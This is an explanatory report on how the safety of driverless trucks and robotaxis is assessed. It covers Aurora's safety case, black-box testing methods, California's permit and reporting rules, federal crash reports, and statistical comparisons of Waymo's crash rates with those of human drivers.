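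Aurora "closes" its safety case before a launch, once it considers the evidence sufficient for a particular truck and set of conditions. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that the company had shared the case with federal and Texas agencies.

Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer. PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, had asked for this because of certain prototype parts in its base vehicle. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that the observer was not necessary for safety, citing nearly 10,000 requirements, 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. Nearly all the confidence had to come from the tests and analysis, because even a perfect record over 6,000 miles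 rules out only failure rates above about one in 2,000 miles.

PACCAR's request was a more effective outside check than an audit of paperwork because Aurora depended on PACCAR for its trucks. The request shows that a company can consider its safety case complete while an important supplier still has reservations, though it doesn't prove that the trucks were unsafe.

Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. If observers would take the wheel in an emergency, the later miles are partly supervised and are weaker evidence that the system is ready, even though Aurora counts them as driverless.

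Aurora then expanded in steps, each tied to a software release. The first release covered Dallas to Houston, the second added night driving, and the third added El Paso. Aurora announced the fourth in February 2026, after more than four million tests. It added Phoenix and allowed driverless trips in rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had restricted Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025.

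By the end of June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles. Even with no injuries, that distance would only rule out injury rates above about nine times the rate RAND used for all US vehicles. Aurora's safety case therefore still depends mainly on other evidence.

In July 2026, Aurora introduced trucks made by International with nobody behind the wheel. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that a roadside-assistance employee may ride in the back on some trips, but not to supervise the driving. Lockridge also reports that Edge Case, an outside reviewer that helped produce UL 4600, found Aurora's safety case "well-structured". That opinion is about the argument, which could still rest on weak evidence.

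PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer at that point, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Removing the observer therefore depended on the make of truck as well as Aurora's software. According to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), Aurora reported in late October that supply delays and quality checks on components had slowed the assembly of new trucks, and that it aimed to reach its planned production rate by early December.

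### A test by outsiders

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan complain that companies disclose little about their test procedures. They propose two tests that treat the vehicle as a black box and need no access to the developer's software or safety case.

The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for pedestrians. The researchers base the scenarios on recordings of human traffic and include easy, moderate and difficult cases, but leave out crashes that nobody could avoid. They run each case three times, and the vehicle fails a skill if it collides even once.

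The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Ordinary simulated traffic would produce too few dangerous moments, so the program makes other vehicles behave dangerously more often and then corrects for this. If P is the probability of a sequence of events in normal traffic and q its probability in the test, each crash counts with weight P/q:

crash rate per run ≈ (sum of the weights of all runs that end in a crash) / (number of runs)

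If a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 100,000 encounters in normal traffic but once in 100 in the test, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is then unbiased for the simulated traffic and takes far fewer runs. Its accuracy for real traffic depends on how realistic the simulation is. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, but the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics.

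Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It never hit pedestrians at a crosswalk, but it hit them in 79 per cent of runs when they crossed elsewhere. The pass mark is strict enough that the system also failed left turns across traffic, although it collided in fewer than 3 per cent of those runs. In the second test, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

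The second test also revealed a fault at a roundabout, where the software planned a new path around another car and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed it after the researchers reported it. The fault appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The first test's stated confidence depends on assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will pass very similar ones, and this fault violates that assumption.

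The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects instead of making it detect them with sensors, so its collisions with pedestrians were failures of planning or control. The test could not show whether a system would notice a child half hidden by a parked van, which is a large part of that hazard. Liu and colleagues did not test Waymo's or Aurora's system, and they acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial ones, so its crash rate does not indicate theirs.

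The researchers tried the first test on a commercial car, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software, on a closed track. It passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. They meant only to show that the method works on a real vehicle. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in four.

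## Permits in stages and compulsory crash reports

Waymo's Safety Board decides when a new version is ready, but the company also needs permits from two state agencies to open a paid driverless service in California. Either agency can later withdraw its permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may use the roads. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates ride-hailing companies such as Uber, decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

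California's first testing rules, which required a driver at the wheel, took effect in September 2014. Permits for driverless testing and for deployment followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The DMV adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026 and phased some in over the following months. The main duties applied by December 2026.

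### California's permits

| Permit | What the company needs first | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, testing with a driver | Tests under controlled conditions, trained test drivers, $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover | Test on public roads with a driver at the wheel, without charging passengers |
| DMV, driverless testing | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, a Level 4 or 5 system, a plan for police and firefighters | Test with nobody in the driver's seat, still without fares |
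| DMV, driverless deployment | 50,000 more miles under the driverless testing permit | Offer the vehicles or rides to the public, including for a fee |
| Commission, pilot | The matching DMV testing permit | Carry the public free of charge |
| Commission, deployment | A DMV deployment permit and, for driverless cars, a passenger safety plan | Charge fares |

The California DMV's conditions come from two sets of rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The Commission created its own permits in decisions issued in 2018 and 2020. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's revision did not change the Commission's requirements.

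Applicants for every DMV permit, including the first, must now describe their safety case. The description must cover how the company investigates incidents and, for the two driverless permits, the average and maximum delay on the link to remote assistants. The company must also explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty, but giving the expected fleet size is optional. The description does not have to include how often assistants step in, a figure that seven developers refused to give Senator Markey's office.

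The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case. That makes its review more independent than an audit that the developer arranges, but the DMV receives only a description of the safety case and may never see all the evidence behind it. The rules also set no maximum crash rate. The DMV approves a deployment if the application convinces it that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, and two reviewers could disagree about what risk is unreasonable. Companies can mark parts of an application as confidential, so outsiders may see even less.

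### What the required miles can show

The rules require a company to drive a set distance but don't specify what results it must achieve. A company whose cars crash ten times in 50,000 miles still meets the distance requirement, though it must submit the crash reports and the DMV can refuse the permit.

By the zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence, driving 50,000 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above 60 per million miles. That is about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes that RAND used, 80 times the rate of reported injuries and 5,500 times the rate of deaths. A car that injured people ten times as often as human drivers do would have about a two-in-three chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. Waymo's school-bus fault, which led to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, would have had a 4 per cent chance of leading to a citation within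 50,000 miles.

A test driver can prevent crashes during the first 50,000 miles, so the two stages together provide less than 100,000 miles of evidence about driverless operation.

The requirement is still useful because it should stop a company whose cars crash every few thousand miles, and it makes each developer drive throughout the operational design domain (ODD) it is applying for. But developers can meet it quickly. Twenty cars driving 4,000 miles a month each would finish a stage in 19 days. If all 100 of Lucid's robotaxis took part in Nuro's driverless tests, each would need to drive only 500 miles.

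A more serious gap opens after deployment. A company needs the DMV's approval before it changes any of seven things:

- the level of automation
- the type of road
- the maximum speed, if it rises by more than 15 miles an hour
- the geographic area
- the days or hours of operation
- the conditions in which the vehicles may not operate
- the make or model of vehicle

The list includes neither fleet size nor new driving software. Bishop and colleagues' method suggests why leaving out fleet size matters. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the system would never cause a mishap, and who accepted a 5 per cent risk, could justify another 150,000 miles after 50,000 without a mishap. A company driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's fleet was in late 2025, would use up that allowance in about half a day. The DMV can ask an applicant how many vehicles it plans to run, but the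 permit has no automatic limit based on the driving record.

The second omission matters because the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus violations changed only the software. Under this list, such a release would not need an amended permit.

Every change on the list requires new evidence. For a deployed car, the company must submit an updated safety case and drive 25,000 test miles. Inside Global Tech points out that manufacturers may have to allow for this lead time when they plan a change. A company must drive the same 25,000 miles to add an hour of evening service as to enter a new city on a foggy coast, although the old record is much more informative about the first than the second. Setting the distance by how different the new conditions are would make better use of the test miles, but the DMV would have to judge that difference case by case.

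### Heavy trucks

California did not allow autonomous trucks of 10,001 pounds or more on its roads until April 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have barred heavy driverless trucks, and the DMV had been working on rules to allow them since then, according to Mishra (2026).

Truck developers must drive 500,000 miles at each of the two testing stages, ten times the distance for cars. Up to 400,000 miles of each stage may come from other states if the developer supplies the same reports that California requires. A developer therefore needs a million miles before driverless deployment, at least 200,000 of them in California. Driving 500,000 miles without an injury would rule out injury rates above about eight times RAND's figure for all vehicles. The stricter requirement is reasonable because trucks do much more harm when they crash, but it still provides very little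 evidence about death rates.

Aurora's nearly 440,000 driverless miles could in principle supply the whole out-of-state share for the second stage, but only if they were recent enough and came from an operational design domain comparable to California's. Long desert motorways in West Texas may be more like the road to Phoenix than a mountain pass in winter.

The trucks must also keep to specified routes, and may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. The rules exclude household removals, oversize loads and tankers carrying bulk liquids.

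### How the DMV can shrink a stage

The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. The 2026 rules add a formal option short of stopping a company entirely. The DMV may reduce the company's fleet, restrict the areas, hours, road types or weather in which its cars operate, or require a person in the vehicle. Developers use the same limits to keep an early stage small.

The DMV normally gives a deployed service 30 days' notice before acting, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. It cited such a hazard when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it has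 dealt with the deficiencies. The rules set no required number of clean miles, so the DMV has to decide what counts as proof that a rare work-zone fault is gone.

Cities gained less, because a company must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when but does not need their consent. Local emergency officials can now order cars out of an area, though, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Such an order might have helped during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when waiting cars blocked junctions, although cars that could not cross a junction without working traffic lights might also have had trouble leaving.

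### From disengagements to system failures

For about a decade, journalists and investors ranked driverless-car companies by their disengagement reports. California required companies with testing permits to report how far their cars drove and how often the software gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. More miles per disengagement does not necessarily mean a safer car.

Suppose one company tests on wide suburban roads and records a disengagement every 20,000 miles. Another tests on the most difficult streets it can find, tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and records one every 2,000 miles. The second company looks ten times worse, but it may have better software and a safer test programme. A company could improve its figure by testing on easier roads, or by encouraging drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would be dangerous.

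The reports also left out driving outside California, tests on private roads and simulation, and deployed services followed different reporting rules (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*). A company could therefore disappear from the ranking as its service matured. The DMV describes the reports as records of individual permit holders, not as comparisons between them.

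In the 2026 rules, the DMV replaced disengagements with "system failures", a change that commenters had supported, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Each month, a company must report every time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the automated driving system from driving reliably, regardless of what the company's simulations predict would have happened next. Waymo can therefore no longer use simulations of the seconds after a takeover to remove an event from the official count.

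Each company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. If a camera fails and the driver takes over, the case is clear. If every component works but the software steers around a school bus and the driver takes over, some companies may report a failure while others may treat it as a takeover they don't need to report. The new figure should contain fewer false alarms than the old one, but it could also miss errors of judgement. Ranking companies by it would be unreliable without checking how each applies the definition.

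Test fleets must report three other things each month:

- Miles driven, separately for tests with and without a driver.
- Immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it.
- Hard braking on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more. This means braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second of speed.

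Hard braking may be a leading indicator, since near misses are more common than crashes, but the rules require ongoing reports of it only during testing, not after deployment. A deployed driverless service reports its miles and immobilisations every quarter, along with its crashes and any safety defects it declares. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours.

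These reports could easily omit the faults that got Waymo into trouble. A car that enters a closed work zone and drives out without hitting anything appears in no routine report unless an officer writes a notice. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for a remote assistant, before driving on, seems to fall outside the definition of an immobilisation. The DMV can demand information about such incidents only once it has heard of them.

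### The Standing General Order

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports nationwide. Its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes on public roads in which an ADS or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed over control just before it.

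The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, and Lin and colleagues still cite it as the current order in September 2026. It relaxed the reporting requirements, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies now report other ADS crashes monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported merely because a vehicle was towed.

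Extending the reporting deadline from one day to five makes little difference to long-term statistics, though it delays NHTSA's response to a new fault. The $1,000 damage threshold lowers reported crash totals even if the cars drive exactly as before. If 10 of a fleet's 40 monthly crashes cause less damage than that, its reported total falls from 40 to 30.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written account of what happened. These are the details outsiders most need to work out why a car crashed and whether a later version has the same fault. Tesla has used this option to withhold its written accounts.

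The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. If one company had 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another had 10 in one million, the first would have 2 crashes per million miles and the second 10. Judged by crash counts alone, the second company would look ten times safer, even though its crash rate is five times higher. The counts can also mislead because several companies may report the same crash, early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and a company with good sensors and data links will learn of more minor crashes than one without them.

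California now requires companies to submit a copy of each federal report on a crash in the state, along with their quarterly mileage. The DMV can therefore calculate a crash rate for each deployed service without relying on figures that a company chooses to publish. If NHTSA rescinds its order, companies in California must still report under the June 2025 rules.

### When reports become rankings

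A crash rate is still not a fair comparison if one fleet drives at night in San Francisco and another on quiet suburban roads. Lin and colleagues use disengagement and crash reports to make a general argument that data collected to monitor a system do not automatically show how it compares with others, even if every entry is accurate. They identify several ways in which the comparison can fail:

- The event may not measure the ability in question. A disengagement partly measures the caution of the test driver.
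- The amount of exposure may be missing or differ between systems, as when the federal order counts crashes without miles.
- The conditions may differ. A record from dry, wide roads does not support a claim about snow.
- The companies may record events differently, or the company under assessment may control the data and choose the benchmark.

Lin and colleagues rate studies that compare crashes per mile with a human benchmark as the strongest of the three kinds of public evidence. Their example is Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million rider-only miles. That study was possible only because Waymo had detailed mileage data, so the people best able to make the comparison also had an interest in its outcome. Lin and colleagues would not exclude company researchers, but want them to disclose their methods and let others repeat the analysis.

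The proposed remedy is an "evaluation contract", a statement of what the evaluator intends to claim, over what exposure and conditions, how events enter the data and who controls them. The evaluator should settle these points before looking at the results, and ideally before deployment, because a company cannot recover data it never logged. The argument is convincing, but this is a position paper with no new measurements. It does not estimate how much the flaws distort any actual ranking, and nobody has yet shown that such a contract would have prevented a bad decision.

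### Safety cases in other laws

California requires both a safety case and a minimum mileage. A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after launch, but it sets no equivalent of California's 50,000 miles. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. Such regulations normally enter into force at least six months after adoption, so manufacturers could not expect approvals under this one before about January 2027.

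The regulation is meant for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union. These countries generally accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer would not have to argue the same case in each one. But an approval based on one country's roads may be weak evidence of safety on another's, so national authorities would still need to check vehicles against local traffic rules and conditions.

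Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a journey with no responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or suffers serious injury. Safety cases depend on the information companies provide, and these penalties give companies a strong reason to include unfavourable results.

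The British government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that pilot permits for taxi-like and bus-like services would be available earlier, from spring 2026. A permit can last up to five years, and a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. That authority can therefore stop the service before it starts, which Californian cities cannot do.

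US federal law does not require approval of an ADS before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and orders recalls afterwards. The standards mostly cover the vehicle itself, such as its brakes and airbags, rather than how well software drives it. A manufacturer can seek an exemption to leave out required equipment, such as certain manual controls, but normally for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

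Congress has debated a national law since 2017. The latest major attempt, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, passed a House subcommittee in February 2026, which is only an early step. The bill would require developers to prepare a safety case and would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year. It would also stop states from setting their own performance requirements for automated driving, which could put parts of California's permit system at risk.

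## What 271 million driverless miles show

Federal crash reports leave out mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that does so, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

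### From crash reports to a crash rate

Waymo has to report minor scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. It therefore compares itself with human drivers on outcomes that police records also capture fairly well: crashes that injured anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside its car. Waymo's crash data come from its federal reports, and the human data come from state police records.

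A federal estimate puts the share of injury crashes never reported to police at 32 per cent, so Waymo raises the police-recorded injury-crash rate for human drivers by almost half to compensate. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

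The next step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. Comparing it with the one-in-200 figure would make it look twice as dangerous as a human driver.

Waymo also adjusts for location. It uses crash and mileage data for human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the human average for that mix of driving. If it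 crashes 2.4 times per million miles, the reduction is 50 per cent with the adjustment and 14 per cent without it. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare, so it can't help show that the cars are safe on the roads California barred them from in November 2026. Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car was properly parked or nothing touched it, because police data don't count such vehicles.

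Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash that both the freeway and no-contact rules exclude. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

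Excluding untouched vehicles from both the robotaxi and human crash counts is fair only if robotaxis and human drivers cause crashes in which their own vehicle is untouched about equally often. A car that tends to fail by stopping in the wrong place may cause more of these crashes. But the effect on the totals is probably small. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment, and the Waymo was untouched in only two.

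### How few serious crashes there are

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. For injury crashes, the human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles and Waymo's rate is 0.67. Multiplying the difference of 3.10 by 271.3 million miles gives the 841 crashes that Waymo says it avoided. This estimate is based on the assumption that average human drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles.

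The 95 per cent reduction is based on three crashes. At 95 per cent confidence, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent. This is strong evidence of a large reduction, but the true factor behind Waymo's claim of "20x fewer" serious crashes could be anywhere from about 7 to 90.

The count could also rise as more records arrive. Waymo's earlier figures, up to December 2025, showed 35 fewer serious crashes and a 92 per cent reduction, which also implies three crashes by Waymo vehicles. The fleet then drove another 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes, but its count did not change. The fleet may have had no serious crashes in that half-year. However, Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the severity, and otherwise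 marks it "unknown". The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV struck a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. If the police classified that injury as incapacitating, the crash belongs in the count.

The 183 injury crashes are enough to break down by type. Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total. Other drivers probably hit the Waymo in most of them, as they did in 48 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed. The collision with the girl in Santa Monica was the only crash the review found in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly share the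 blame. Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. However, the reviewers relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

### Deaths and RAND's 275 million miles

RAND calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be enough to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's fleet has driven nearly that far, but news accounts identify two fatal crashes by June 2026, with one death in each. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category.

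On 19 January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five, according to SegmentFault. On 14 September 2025 in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another driver then struck the motorcyclist and fled, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025). Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, classifies the Tempe crash as fatal. Both crashes meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of the three.

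With no deaths, the 95 per cent upper limit on the expected number is about 3. With two fatal crashes, it is the value of μ that solves

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05

which is 6.3. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than twice RAND's human figure of 1.09. The observed rate, 0.74, is lower than the human figure, but two events are too few to establish that the true rate is. To bring the upper limit down to 1.09, the fleet would have to reach about 578 million miles without another fatal crash.

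RAND's figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so it isn't quite the right comparison. The insurers' institute study of July 2026 has data for a closer one. On non-freeway roads in the same urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in six fatal crashes instead of two. A fleet no better than human drivers would do that well by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so even in this comparison the difference narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The comparison may also make Waymo look safer than it is, since about a fifth of the human crashes in the data happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour.

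In both fatal crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Counting only deaths that Waymo's software caused would give a count of zero, with an upper limit on the death rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles. But a fair comparison would then have to exclude the fatal crashes that human drivers were in but did not cause, which would mean assigning blame in thousands of crashes.

The total also combines miles driven by many software versions. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million of the miles by the end of 2024 and 100 million in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 pace, a release in service for six weeks would accumulate 23 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper limit on its death rate would be 13 per 100 million miles, 12 times RAND's figure.

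Waymo replies that researchers often pool data from different versions of a technology, for example when they study automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether a technology has reduced crashes, but it provides little evidence about the next release, for which Waymo relies on its safety case.

Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. It points instead to simulations of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because those simulations start from human mistakes, they may not reveal new ways a driverless car could kill someone.

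### The insurers' institute study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, instead removes minor crashes from Waymo's figures.

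The analysis began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with Level 4 vehicles. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. The authors excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, plus two with missing descriptions, which left 736. They then read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Two of the three authors had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They kept doubtful cases, which makes the result less favourable to Waymo. Of the 159 crashes that remained, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

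| Place | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3–4% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent than for human drivers. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often.

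IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the Austin difference as 4 per cent, but this figure is meaningless because it is based on only two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and calculated that its injury-crash rate there was 84 per cent below the human benchmark.

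The San Francisco result probably understates Waymo's advantage. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the result, and the institute's figures support this. Human drivers have similar rates of recorded injury crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix, but San Francisco has half as many recorded crashes overall. Many minor crashes there probably never enter the police data. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than human drivers'.

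### Empty cars, newer cars and average drivers

A crash puts fewer people at risk of injury when the car is empty. In the institute's data, Waymo's car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Of those 31, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with passengers.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which could account for part of the reduction in injuries. When crashes with unknown injuries were counted as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's injury crash rate was 75 per cent below the human rate. If its empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied cars, the reduction would have been about 66 per cent. This estimate is rough, because empty and occupied cars may drive at different times and in different places.

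Waymo replies that its figures also count injuries to people outside its vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 per cent, about as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

Empty miles raise another problem, because a private driver would not have driven many of them. The 841 avoided crashes may therefore overstate the benefit to a city. But human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile, so Waymo's cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before the benefit disappeared. (This ignores any effect of the extra traffic on other people's crashes.)

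Waymo's cars are also newer than the average human-driven car. To test how much this matters, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, as Jang reports. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Newer cars have fewer claims, but their age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

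A better objection is that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo can compare its software with an attentive driver in simulation, but nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their real crash rate. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but warn that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

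Professional drivers would be a natural middle standard for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but it used data from only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

### Who supplies the figures

Waymo chose the outcomes, built the human benchmark and measured its own mileage, but it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The institute did its own count and found a similar reduction in injury crashes. It found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, compared with Waymo's figures of 0.67 and 3.77. The institute's rates were lower because it used a stricter test for Waymo's crashes, did not correct for unreported crashes by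 human drivers and used wider areas.

The institute still relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. But if the true difference were zero, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to produce a 68 per cent reduction.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but without mileage data it can't show how often any company crashes.

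Researchers have also agreed on rules for such studies. In 2025, Teoh, Kidd and 13 others, including some Waymo researchers, wrote the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It recommends reconciling differences in crash reporting and matching human and driverless data as closely as possible. The checklist is now being developed into an international standard.

It also recommends reporting crashes per mile, because miles between crashes can mislead. Suppose one system goes a million miles between crashes where human drivers go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where human drivers go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further than human drivers, but the first system's crash rate is 25 per cent lower than theirs and the second's is 50 per cent lower.

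### What a good average can hide

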